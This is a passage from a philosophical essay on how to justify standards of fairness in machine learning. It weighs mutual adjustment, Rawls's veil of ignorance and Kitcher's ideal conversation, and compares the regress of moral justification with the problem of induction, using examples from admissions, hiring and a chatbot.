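This is how most people reason about such things, and it allows for error in both principles and particular judgments. Its weakness is that a group can settle on principles that simply fit its prejudices. The panel at St George's could have adjusted its principles until they justified all its rejections. That would have been harder if its members had also had to consider how the rejected applicants would have performed as doctors and what those applicants thought of the principles. Even then, people who start from very different judgments may end up with different standards that are each consistent.

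The remaining reply is to use a fair procedure to choose the standard. In Rawls's best-known version, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. They might have to choose between two admissions programs when 80% of applicants belong to a large group and 20% to a small one. The first program makes errors on 10% of the large group and 30% of the small group, an average of 14%. The second makes errors on 18% of both groups.

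Someone behind the veil who wants the best overall chance of a correct decision will choose the first program, while someone who wants to avoid the worst position will choose the second. The veil prevents both from favoring their own group, but it doesn't determine how cautious they should be. Silva cites a similar criticism, that Rawls built assumptions about risk and equality into the principles he derived.

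Philip Kitcher's proposal is even harder to apply. He would accept a value judgment if all human beings would endorse it in an ideal conversation that aimed to give everyone a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life. Silva reports the philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi's objection that nobody knows what such a conversation would conclude, so nobody can compare an actual decision with it. The proposal also assumes a moral standard in the conversation's aim. An actual vote has a known result, but someone must decide who may vote and how to count the votes.

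Procedures therefore don't end the regress either, but they can shorten it, because people who disagree about the text filter may find it easier to agree on how to decide. Of the three replies, mutual adjustment seems the most useful to a designer, since it can take account of both a procedure's results and the complaints of people who lost under it. It offers no guarantee, and a designer who uses it has to stay willing to revise the standard.

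### Is the regress worse for morals than for induction?

Claims about which biases are just face a regress of justification, but so does induction, since the assumption that the future will resemble the past also needs support. The regress is therefore not enough to show that talk of just biases is merely opinion. Antony describes Hume's answer to the problem of induction as practical, because it rests on the observation that people can't help reasoning inductively and that things seem to go well when they do.

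Bad inductive standards can also pass their own tests. Suppose an engineer believes in anti-cross-validation, which keeps whichever method has made the most errors, and uses it to choose between itself and ordinary cross-validation. Anti-cross-validation has the worse record, so it wins. The selectors at St George's would have approved their standard in much the same way if they had used it to judge itself. In either case, passing its own test shows very little about whether a standard is good.

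When a badly chosen digit reader sends letters to the wrong towns, people complain, whatever method the engineer prefers. An unjust standard can last for years without such complaints, because the people who apply it are satisfied and those it harms may not know. This difference doesn't refute the parallel in principle, since past misdirected letters count against the method only if the future resembles the past. But nearly everyone already assumes that it does. Antony suggests that humans share many basic cognitive biases, while people's views about what applicants deserve differ a great deal.

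Moral arguments about machine learning also need induction, so they have both problems. Someone who defends the hiring constraint has to predict how candidates will perform and explain why overlooking good ones is wrong. The practical defense of induction also depends on a value judgment, because "things go well" means they go well for someone. People dispute that judgment far more often when the goal is to choose employees than when it is to deliver a letter.

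So the regress is probably no worse logically for moral standards, but it does more damage in practice, and how much more depends on the case. The hiring company can recheck its records and may find that most of its dispute was about facts. The chatbot's makers can measure how often it misunderstands people who speak a dialect, but they can't settle by measurement how many such misunderstandings to accept in exchange for better prose.
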